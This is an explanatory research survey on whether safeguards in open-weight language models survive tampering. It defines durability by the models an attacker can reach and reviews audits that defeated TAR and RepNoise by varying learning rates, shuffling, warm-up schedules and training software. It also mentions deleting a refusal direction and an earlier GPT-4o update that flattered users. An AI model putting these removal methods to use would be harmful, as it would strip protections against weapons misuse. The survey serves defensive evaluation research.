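# Tamper resistance defined by the harmful models an attacker can reach

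## Open weights, safeguards and tampering

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It calculates each prediction using numbers called weights, or parameters. A model can have from a few hundred million to hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Any information the model has about chemistry or French grammar is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights file and the code that runs the calculation has the whole model.

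Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it as an open-weight model that anyone can download, as Alibaba does with Qwen3 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes with publication. Anyone who has the weights can run the model where nobody monitors its use, share copies and alter the weights. Filters that screen requests and answers offer no protection, because they are separate programs that a user can leave out. The developer also cannot withdraw the copies people already have. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million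 times a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models, depending on the capability.

To survive publication, a safeguard therefore has to be built into the weights themselves. Tampering is any change someone makes to these weights to remove the safeguard or restore a capability the developer removed. Most research on tampering is about fine-tuning.

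### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen body of text. For each passage, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the right token a low probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token to which the model gave a one-in-two chance contributes about 0.69, and a token at one in a hundred about 4.6. The program then works out the gradient, which records for every weight how quickly the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

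$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss at those weights, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Hundreds of steps can barely change a model if the learning rate is very low, but when it is too high, the steps overshoot, the loss stops falling and the model may lose its fluency. No formula gives the right value in advance, so people who fine-tune models usually try several.

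They also choose the data, the number of passages per step, which weights can change, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The equation shows the simplest optimizer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that saves computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. An attack procedure is one complete set of such choices, made in order to tamper with the model.

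In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models by training them for two passes over a collection of biology papers. The run had roughly 10,000 steps of 16 passages each, with up to 2,048 tokens per passage, and covered about 305 million tokens in total. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors.

Most fine-tuning has no hostile purpose, but it can still damage safeguards. A model trained to refuse harmful requests often refuses far fewer of them after someone adapts it to a specialist field. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) aims to repair this damage.

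### Three kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer trains a finished model further, either on harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding it for refusing rather than complying. The knowledge needed to comply stays in the weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compared weights before and after such training and found that the difference lay in a few directions (patterns of change across many weights) and acted mainly on unsafe requests. For one of the weaker training methods, pushing the weights further along the same difference made the model harder to trick into compliance without changing how it handled safe requests. Such a concentrated change is also easy to undo. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* builds on a 2024 finding that deleting a single "refusal direction" from certain weight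 matrices permanently disables refusal.

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method whose loss has two parts, $L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. The forget term pushes the model's intermediate calculations on hazardous text toward a pattern that stands for a novice's ignorance. The retain term holds its calculations on ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The training alters only three neighboring layers. All the other weights keep their values from the original training, which included hazardous papers, so it is unclear whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to reach. Li and colleagues largely failed to extract it with adversarial prompts and with small classifiers that read the model's internal states. They designed the method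 for closed models, though, and none of those tests changed the weights.

Data filtering acts earlier. The developer removes harmful documents before training, so the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after screening out about 8% of documents with a list of key terms drawn from hazardous biology papers. An attacker who tampers with such a model has little harmful knowledge to recover and must supply it from outside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. But a developer has to decide on filtering before paying for training, and a filtered model can still use a harmful passage that someone pastes into the prompt. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole technical fields but much less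 well for simple tendencies such as toxic language, and that one attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective.

### The usual yardstick

Testing these safeguards requires a measure of harmful ability that researchers can publish without spreading the harm. The common choice is WMDP-bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Biosecurity specialists wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a model of 7 billion parameters, its WMDP-bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU average hides a large drop in introductory virology.

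A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Someone who cannot answer these questions probably cannot help build a weapon, and Li and colleagues argue that the same is true of a model. But a model that answers them well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues held back 122 questions too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

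The multiple-choice format is a weaker point. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a rise from 25% to 40% after an attack need not mean that a model has recovered any knowledge of biology. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which left 868, and also used a version in which the model judges each answer separately. Scores from different papers may not be comparable simply because the papers used different versions of the test.

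A model's general-knowledge score matters as much as its score on harmful tasks when judging both defenses and attacks. Overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model perfectly resistant to tampering, but it would also make the model useless. Similarly, fine-tuning that removes every refusal but ruins the model's reasoning doesn't produce much of a threat, so for most purposes a "harmful" model has to be both able to do the harmful task and generally competent.

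### One path and every path

"This model withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning" and "nobody with this budget can make this model harmful" are claims about different things. The first reports the result of one experiment, in which somebody chose an optimizer, a learning rate and a data set, ran the procedure, and found that the harmful score was still low at the end. The second covers every way of changing the weights that is possible within the budget, including ways nobody has tried yet.

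*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper assumes an adversary with limited compute and gives "fine-tuning for 500 steps" as an example of a reasonable limit. It tests models against as many as 26 attacks with varied learning rates, optimizers and data. Even so, the number of steps is a poor measure of an attacker's budget, because one step may process 16 passages or a thousand, and the attacker can use a different learning rate from the tester's.

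The choice of learning rate can decide the result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a TAR-defended model at several learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model scored about 31% on WMDP-bio after 510 steps, but at a rate five times higher it reached 61% after about 126 steps. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate could have truthfully reported that the model withstood 510 steps of fine-tuning.

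An attacker can try five learning rates, one per run, and keep the best result. The failed runs also use compute, so the attacker's budget has to include them. The developer cannot revise the weights after release. One successful attack within the budget is enough to refute a claim that the model resists tampering at that budget, while one failed attack does very little to support it.

An attacker can also reach a harmful model without training. Deleting the refusal direction, for example, edits the weight matrices directly, so a test that counts fine-tuning steps would record zero. Casper and colleagues list other changes known to weaken safeguards, including pruning (removing weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). They note that nobody has yet tried these adversarially against models built to resist tampering.

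Testing many attacks gives much better evidence about a safeguard than testing one recipe. For each pairing of model and attack, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran a search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful outcome that lowered the model's general-ability score by no more than a tenth. All 21 models failed against at least one attack. Searches like this are good at showing that a safeguard fails, but if one of the models had survived, the result would have covered only nine attacks at 40 settings each. Showing that a safeguard holds against every path requires an argument about all the models that some procedure could produce within the budget.

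Any such budget needs an upper limit. An attacker able to train a comparable model from scratch does not need the defended weights, and both Tamirisa and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues exclude that case. Below that limit, Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim they set is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They report that developers of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best result confirmed by other teams is resistance to several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Much of the gap probably arises because other teams do not limit themselves to the attack recipe that the developers tuned their defense against.

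Casper and colleagues also doubt that requiring thousands of fine-tuning steps does much to stop attackers, since that many steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether attackers would struggle to find suitable training data. Developers publish little that would settle the matter. Of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organization, none came with documentation that mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with a report on tests of hostile fine-tuning.

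The field has not agreed on a unit for "onerous"; tokens, steps, compute and effort are all in use. There are four broader kinds of measure. Most audits report the harmful score under a fixed recipe, or the steps needed to reach some score, which is easy to obtain but describes only one path. Weight-space distance is the length of the difference between two models' lists of weights, and is useful only if distant models are hard to reach. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that reaches a target score on the harmful task when given the defended weights. Sample complexity is the smallest number of task examples from which some learner can reach that score. The last two measures already account for the attacker's freedom to choose a method, because they take the minimum over all programs or learners.

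## Defining durability by the models an attacker can reach

A claim that covers every path an attacker could take has to specify which resulting models count as harmful and what resources an attacker may use to produce them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that a developer's risk analysis has to consider the whole range of versions that users might make from a released model, including by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The definition below treats that range as a set and depends on whether the set contains a harmful model. The notation combines ideas from several papers and is not standard in the field.

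### The harmful set

Let $s(M)$ be the score of a model $M$ on some harmful task and $g(M)$ its score on a test of general ability. The harmful set contains every model that clears a bar on both:

$$H = \{M : s(M) \ge s^*,\; g(M) \ge g^*\}$$

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to spell out what a defense must achieve, lets the defender set the harm threshold and suggests two options. The strict option requires that the model be no more harmful after an attack than it was before. The lenient option requires only that it be less harmful than an undefended model would be after the same attack. The paper accepts the lenient threshold as an early research goal for difficult data sets but does not consider meeting it a real defense.

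The same paper also requires "stability", meaning that the defended model should be about as useful as the original. The bar $g^*$ applies instead to the model the attacker ends up with.

Membership in $H$ depends only on how a model behaves. If two models have different weights but always give the same outputs, either both are in $H$ or neither is. The models in $H$ can differ in size from the defended model, because an attacker who has the weights can add layers or otherwise change the architecture.

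### The attacker's budget

The budget has three parts: compute $c$, data $n$ and information $b$.

Compute includes the failed runs, the tests that show whether a candidate works, and any preparation before training starts. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) count only the training updates made after preparation, and they note that any claim about total compute has to state the compute used for preparation separately.

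Data is the number of examples of the harmful task that the attacker has. Information, measured in bits, is anything else useful that the defended weights and the examples don't supply. It might be a working learning rate, the location of the layers a safeguard altered, or a recipe somebody else found. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing defenses against attackers who know how the defense works. For example, if a guarantee assumes gradient descent, such an attacker may switch to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Researchers usually publish their defenses, so it seems safest to assume that every attacker already knows how the defense works and to count only what remains secret or unknown toward $b$.

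Without a limit on information, the definition would be useless because no release could be durable. An attacker could produce any harmful model by ignoring the defended weights and copying the harmful model's weights from a list. This takes no data and hardly any compute, so limits on $c$ and $n$ alone would not rule it out. A limit on information can, because the attacker must already have the harmful model in the form of that list, which is about 110 billion bits long for a model with 6.9 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

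Hand-picked examples would create a similar loophole, because someone could encode weights in the choice of examples. The data budget therefore covers examples drawn at random from the material an attacker could plausibly collect, and any selection that helps the attacker counts toward $b$.

### The reachable set

Write $\theta$ for the defended weights, $D$ for the attacker's examples and $A$ for a procedure of any kind that takes both and produces a model. The reachable set is

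$$R(\theta; c, n, b) = \{A(\theta, D) : \text{compute}(A) \le c,\; |D| \le n,\; \text{length}(A) \le b\}$$

The length of $A$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the procedure to someone who already has standard training software. A safeguard is durable at the budget $(c, n, b)$ if the reachable set contains no harmful model:

$$R(\theta; c, n, b) \cap H = \varnothing$$

Durability is defined only relative to a budget. Increasing any part of the budget can only add models to $R$, so a safeguard that is durable at one budget is also durable at every smaller one. If an attack succeeds at some budget, the safeguard is not durable at any larger budget either.

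Most training procedures involve chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the condition becomes that no procedure within the budget produces a model in $H$ with probability above some small $\delta$. That probability has to cover all of the attacker's runs together. If a single run succeeds 1% of the time and the budget allows 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

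Earlier work used "reachability" more narrowly. In *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018) wanted to predict when a network trained for one task would adapt to another. They calculated the probability that stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of training on small random batches, would take the network from a solution of the first task to a solution of the second in a given time. This probability is the product of two factors. One depends only on how good the starting and finishing points are. The other adds up the routes between them and is large only if likely routes exist. Stochastic gradient descent may fail to get from one task to another even when the two are close by a measure that ignores the training method.

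Such a gap exists only for a particular training method, and an attacker can use another, so a developer can't rely on the gap as a safeguard. This is why $R$ includes the outputs of every procedure.

### Hitting times and certificates

Researchers who study fine-tuning attacks usually count steps. In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues start from a single attack procedure $A$. Its hitting time is the first step $t$ at which the expected loss on the attack data falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

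$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

If the loss never falls that far, the hitting time is infinite. For a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$, they take the infimum over its members, which for step counts is just the smallest value:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

A certificate is a lower bound on this quantity, calculated from some property of the released weights. A certificate of 1,000 proves that no attack in the family reaches the threshold in fewer than 1,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues call a certificate "attack-relative" when the family contains only one attack.

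A test with one fixed recipe therefore measures the hitting time for a family of one attack. Adding attacks to the family can never raise the minimum hitting time, because the fastest of the old attacks is still available, but it can lower it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati and colleagues, tests a TAR-defended model at several learning rates. A fivefold increase in the rate reduced the number of steps needed to about 126. Adding a rate ten times the lowest reduces the minimum to about 66, and adding one thirty times the lowest does not reduce it further.

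Hitting times and reachable sets can still give different results, partly because the hitting time uses the average loss over many possible runs. Suppose 90% of runs end with a loss of 2.0 and 10% end with a loss of 0.1. The average is 1.81, so with a threshold of 0.5 the hitting time is infinite. But an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one run that ends below the threshold.

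They can also disagree because the family leaves out some attacks. *Removing Information Content* includes a small model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, which multiplies its input by $uv$. The target task is to return the input unchanged, which requires $uv = 1$. A release with $u = 0$ and $v = 1$ always outputs zero, and so does a release with both weights at zero. From the first release, one step of gradient descent solves the task. From the second, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights and the hitting time for this attack is infinite. But an attacker could set both weights to 1, or increase both slightly and then train as usual.

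*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, where harmfulness never passes the threshold however long training lasts, from weak resistance, where it passes only after more steps than the attacker can run. Even strong resistance does not establish that $R$ and $H$ have no overlap, since the paper considers only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and leaves out model editing and reinforcement learning. Recent work has aimed for less than strong resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a method called BECON against fine-tuning on harmful instructions, with several learning rates and training lengths. BECON helped in every setting, but the paper concludes that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and stronger resistance reduced general performance.

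### Trading information for compute

The parts of the attacker's budget are partly interchangeable. For example, knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that turning the defended model into the harmful one requires setting six bits in the weights correctly, and that the attacker can try a setting, test the resulting model and recognize success. An attacker who knows none of the correct values needs up to $2^6 = 64$ trials. Knowing three of them reduces this to at most eight trials, knowing five to at most two, and knowing all six to one.

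If one trial costs one unit of compute, the attacker is certain to succeed when

$$b + \log_2 c \ge 6$$

Each extra bit of information halves the compute an attacker needs. An attacker below this line may still succeed by luck. For example, three known bits and two trials give a one-in-four chance of success, which would violate any sensible choice of $\delta$. A developer who sets a compute limit but ignores what attackers may know, or learn from each other, has therefore fixed only one term of this sum.

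The same sum appears in the theory of computation. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, an article first published in 1984, defines a quantity called $Kt$. With running time measured in powers of two, it is

$$Kt(x \mid y) = \min_p \left(|p| + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\right)$$

where the minimum covers every program $p$ that produces $x$ when given $y$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Here $y$ would be the defended weights and $x$ a harmful model. In the example, a six-bit program that runs for one unit of time gives a $Kt$ of 6. Levin states that searching through candidates in order of increasing $Kt$ is the fastest way, up to a constant factor, to solve any problem whose solutions a program can check efficiently.

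*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains how such a search works. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length $l$ a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time. A program one bit longer gets half as much time and so takes twice as long to finish, the same relationship between bits and time as in the six-switch example. The guide also notes that the constant factors are enormous, so nobody could use the search in this form. Still, the search shows that adding bits to the logarithm of compute makes sense for problems much less tidy than the example.

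The example assumes that the attacker can recognize success. An attacker who can build 64 candidate models gains nothing without a way to tell which one works. A test set solves this problem, but its questions count against the attacker's data budget.

It also assumes that the attacker learns only whether a trial succeeded or failed. If the harmful score rose a little with every correct switch, the attacker could flip the switches one at a time, keep the changes that helped, and finish in about seven tests instead of 64. Fine-tuning gets this kind of graded feedback from the gradient, which gives the direction to move every weight at once, so it can change billions of weights without trying combinations. $Kt$ allows for this because it is a minimum over all programs, including short ones that follow gradients.

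Without such feedback, the maximum compute needed to guess missing information doubles with each missing bit. If each trial took about 34 processor-hours, as did the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models, guessing ten bits would take up to about 35,000 processor-hours, and guessing twenty would take up to about 36 million. An attacker can search for a good learning rate this way but could not feasibly guess a large body of missing biology. That knowledge has to come from examples, another model or the defended weights themselves.

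### Harmful models within reach without the release

An attacker who can train a capable model from scratch on unfiltered data can reach $H$ whatever the developer does. Write $R(\varnothing; c, n, b)$ for the set of models an attacker can reach without the release. A procedure is free to ignore the weights it receives, so

$$R(\varnothing; c, n, b) \subseteq R(\theta; c, n, b)$$

If an attacker's budget is large enough to reach $H$ without the release, no safeguard on the release can be durable at that budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* accepts this limit and leaves it to compute governance (controls on access to large amounts of computing hardware) to address attackers who can train from scratch.

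The ceiling is lower for an attacker who already has another capable model. If $W$ is the set of models the attacker holds, the useful comparison is between what the attacker can reach from $W$ alone and from $W$ together with $\theta$. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points to research of this kind, in which researchers adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with existing open and closed models to estimate the added risk.

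Such a comparison measures the risk a new model adds rather than the durability of its safeguards. If attackers can already reach $H$ from $W$ with little effort, a new model with no safeguard may add very little risk. Each published model also becomes part of $W$ for the next release, so a series of releases could add a lot to what attackers can do even if each one adds only a little.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) formally defines immunization by comparing the attacker's task with and without the released model. The attacker trains a linear classifier on top of a feature extractor, the part of a model that turns raw input into a more useful form. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. Each step of gradient descent is guaranteed to cut the squared distance to the solution by at least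 a tenth when the condition number is 10, and by at least a thousandth when it is 1,000. The extractor counts as immunized only if the condition number for the harmful task is much higher with its features than with the raw input, other tasks become no harder, and the model still does its original job well.

This is the right kind of comparison, but it also illustrates the ceiling. An attacker who finds that the features make the task harder can go back to the raw input, so the extra difficulty affects only someone who keeps using the features as supplied. For the linear extractors that Zheng and colleagues analyze, the attacker can recover the raw input by multiplying by an inverse matrix, if one exists.

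In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a target task and then used unlearning to remove the ability. Recovering it took 252 steps on average over three runs. A model that had never trained on the task took only 75 steps, and one with random weights took more than 1,000.

| Starting point | Steps to recover the target ability |
|---|---|
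| After unlearning | 252 on average |
| Never trained on the target task | 75 on average |
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |

The unlearned model would save an attacker a lot of work compared with starting from random weights. But an attacker who can also get the ordinary pretrained model could start there instead and need at most 75 steps. The models are not perfectly matched, because the one without target training did worse on the ability that unlearning was meant to preserve. The unlearned model took 252 steps to recover on average, but one copy recovered in 25 steps instead of 280 after function-preserving rescaling, which changes the weights without changing any output. Whether releasing the unlearned model helps an attacker therefore depends on which procedures the comparison allows.

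### Which attacker to plan for

Researchers disagree about which of the many budgets below the ceiling matter. In one online exchange, a critic objected that a defense had been tested against only one pass over 10,000 examples, a tiny attack compared with the cost of pretraining. The critic argued that a defender worried about an open-source community removing a model's refusals should expect a budget of at least $1 million. The critic considered 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch more realistic for a state or a large terrorist group, and saw no promising way to stop an attacker with that much money.

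A researcher who had worked on the defense agreed that the attacks had been "baby" sized and that the defense would not affect groups able to train a model from scratch, but still saw value in defenses against everyone else. If frontier models come to cost billions of dollars and governments can detect training runs of that size, a safeguard that costs nearly as much to remove as a new model costs to train would be worth having.

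Current practice is far from these positions. Casper and colleagues put the cost of thousands of fine-tuning steps at tens of dollars, and a budget of $1 million is ten thousand to a hundred thousand times that. At the exchange rate above, the difference equals another 13 to 17 bits of information. Results at the small budget provide very little evidence about the large one. They can still matter for accidental damage and casual misuse, where nobody will spend a million dollars, so a developer should state which of these attackers a safeguard is meant to stop.

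### Tests can refute durability but cannot prove it

A successful attack proves that $R$ and $H$ overlap at the budget used, but a failed attack rules out only one procedure, and nobody can test them all. In terms of hitting times, each successful attack gives an upper bound on the infimum. More testing can tighten that bound, but a certificate requires a lower bound, which testing cannot provide.

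Even a modest grid of tests takes a lot of computation. Testing every combination of five learning rates, four optimizers, three batch sizes and ten datasets requires 600 runs. At 34 processor-hours each, that is about 20,000 processor-hours, not counting tests of model editing, merging and pruning. Casper and colleagues report that the contents of the fine-tuning data strongly affect whether an attack works, and that nobody yet knows which settings a thorough test needs and which are redundant. Knowing more about this would reduce the computation needed and make failed attacks more informative, but they still would not prove that a model resists tampering.

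A proof of durability has to limit what any permitted attack can achieve. Rosati and colleagues explain why this is harder than predicting that an attack will work. Showing that an attack is fast only requires a minimum on the progress each of its steps makes, but showing that all attacks in a family are slow requires a maximum that holds for every step they could take, at every point they could pass through. Establishing that maximum requires limits on step sizes and on how the model's response to training changes during the attack, which a measurement of the weights at release does not provide. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests looking for a lower bound on the number of examples, rather than steps, needed to undo a defense.

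In principle, a developer could calculate exactly how much computation an attacker needs. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, $Kt$ is computable, because it is essentially the logarithm of the time that the universal search takes. But calculating it means running that search until it succeeds, so the developer would have to do all of the attacker's computation to measure it.

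## What audits show when the training procedure varies

An audit of a published safeguard keeps the defended weights fixed and changes the attack. TAR is a useful example because its developers released defended weights and code in 2024, and several teams have since attacked models defended with it.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They first unlearned hazardous biology by pushing the model's internal calculations on such text toward random vectors. This step alone lowered the WMDP-bio score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. TAR adds a second stage to prevent that recovery, a loop that runs 750 times:

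1. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, it measures how uncertain the copy's predictions are on hazardous text that the simulated attack did not use.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the attack would leave those predictions more uncertain, while a second term preserves general ability.

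If $A$ is a simulated attack and $\theta$ the weights before it, the loop looks for the weights that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is uncertain, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the end of a 64-step attack is impractical for a model this size. TAR therefore works out the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

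The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the defense for raising the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps but left it low later. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

For biology, the loop uses six simulated attacks, which combine three choices of data with two learning rates and are otherwise alike. The 26 test attacks run for 500 steps each. They add other optimizers, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, and two of them use LoRA, but most use one of the same two learning rates. After these attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2% on WMDP-bio on average, compared with 64.9% for the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. TAR also lowered general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving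 refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

An average over attacks understates the risk, because an attacker needs only the best one. For example, if 24 attacks ended at 33% and two at 62%, the average would be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates varied.

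In an experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR's resistance depended closely on which attacks were simulated in training. Earlier versions of TAR had failed against an attack that mixes harmless and hazardous biology in sequence. When training didn't include that attack, the attack raised the WMDP-bio score to 58.7%. When training included a 64-step version, the 500-step attack reached only 29.7%, and the average score across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses, which seems right. But it also means that the earlier model would have looked much more durable to anyone who hadn't thought of this attack.

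### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In a preprint of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues put the attacker's limit at 1,000 to 5,000 steps and claim in the abstract that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the abstract of the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), they claim only "hundreds" of steps.

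An appendix to the paper suggests why. Fine-tuning programs usually shuffle the training examples, and the order depends on a random seed. A standard software component had silently overridden the seeds that Tamirisa and colleagues chose and used a default one instead, so their original tests included only orders already used in training the defense. After they corrected this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. In every run the loss stayed high for about 500 steps, and then the runs diverged. The defense therefore held for 500 steps in all the orders they tried, but whether it held for 1,000 depended on the random order.

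### Repeating the same attack

An outside audit revealed the problem with the shuffling order. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, another 2024 defense. RepNoise pushes a model's internal calculations on harmful questions toward noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

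Qi and colleagues audited RepNoise using its published weights, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code never did, so every run of an attack was identical. With shuffling on, they ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

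Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, with 1,000 steps per run. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP-bio. Those figures all fell within the range of the new results, but the best of five runs passed 60% for each attack, compared with 70.5% for the original model and 25% expected from guessing. These runs exceed the 500-step limit in the later version of the TAR paper, so they contradict the claim about thousands of steps but don't settle the one about hundreds.

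The number of repeats matters because a few failures rule out very little. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. An attack that works 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row, so at the usual 5% level, three failures can't rule out success rates up to 63%. Five failures lower that limit to 45%, and an auditor would need about 300 to lower it to 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to that attack procedure.

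### Changing ordinary details

Qi and colleagues also replaced the custom training code with a widely used public program, a change that a developer might not consider part of the attack. With the same nominal settings, the new program made the attacks on both defenses more reliable. Against RepNoise, it made the model as harmful as its undefended counterpart. The two programs differed slightly, including in which tokens counted toward the loss.

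A modest change to the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect on TAR. Many fine-tuning runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a very low value. One of the original attacks had a short warm-up and sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and let the rate decline afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently.

The loss curves explain why. With the original schedules, the gradients were very large at the start of the attack, and the loss rose sharply in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates damaged the model so badly that later training could not repair it. Smaller early steps avoided most of the spike, and the loss then fell smoothly. TAR had made one training path from the starting point likely to fail, but an attacker could still reach the harmful models by another.

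The attacker may not need hazardous text. Fine-tuning on biology passages whose content TAR was supposed to preserve also recovered much of the WMDP-bio score. Some of those passages may have covered material in the test, but the result suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the defended weights. Auditors who assume that the attacker's main obstacle is getting hazardous examples would therefore overestimate how durable this safeguard is.

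The auditors raised the first published TAR model's score on WMDP-bio without using the attack. The model scored near 25% when they presented each question in the standard test format, but consistently above 45% when they presented the same questions in its usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve general ability. They cleaned the data and released a second model without the problem.

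The second model had a different one. Asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is, it often replied with nonsense. Both versions also did very badly on GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic problems, as the auditors' results show:

| Test | No defense | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
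| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

Judged by MMLU alone, the loss of general ability would have seemed moderate. The final row shows that both TAR models also complied with more harmful requests than the original did, which is surprising for a safeguard. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may have overwritten some of the earlier refusal training. A developer comparing safeguards therefore needs several tests of general ability as well as several attacks.

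### Changing only the learning rate

The results for TAR at different learning rates come from a wider sweep, in which Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models with ten earlier defenses at five rates, three times each, and recorded how many steps each model needed to pass 60% on WMDP-bio. Other defenses lost their apparent resistance in the same way:

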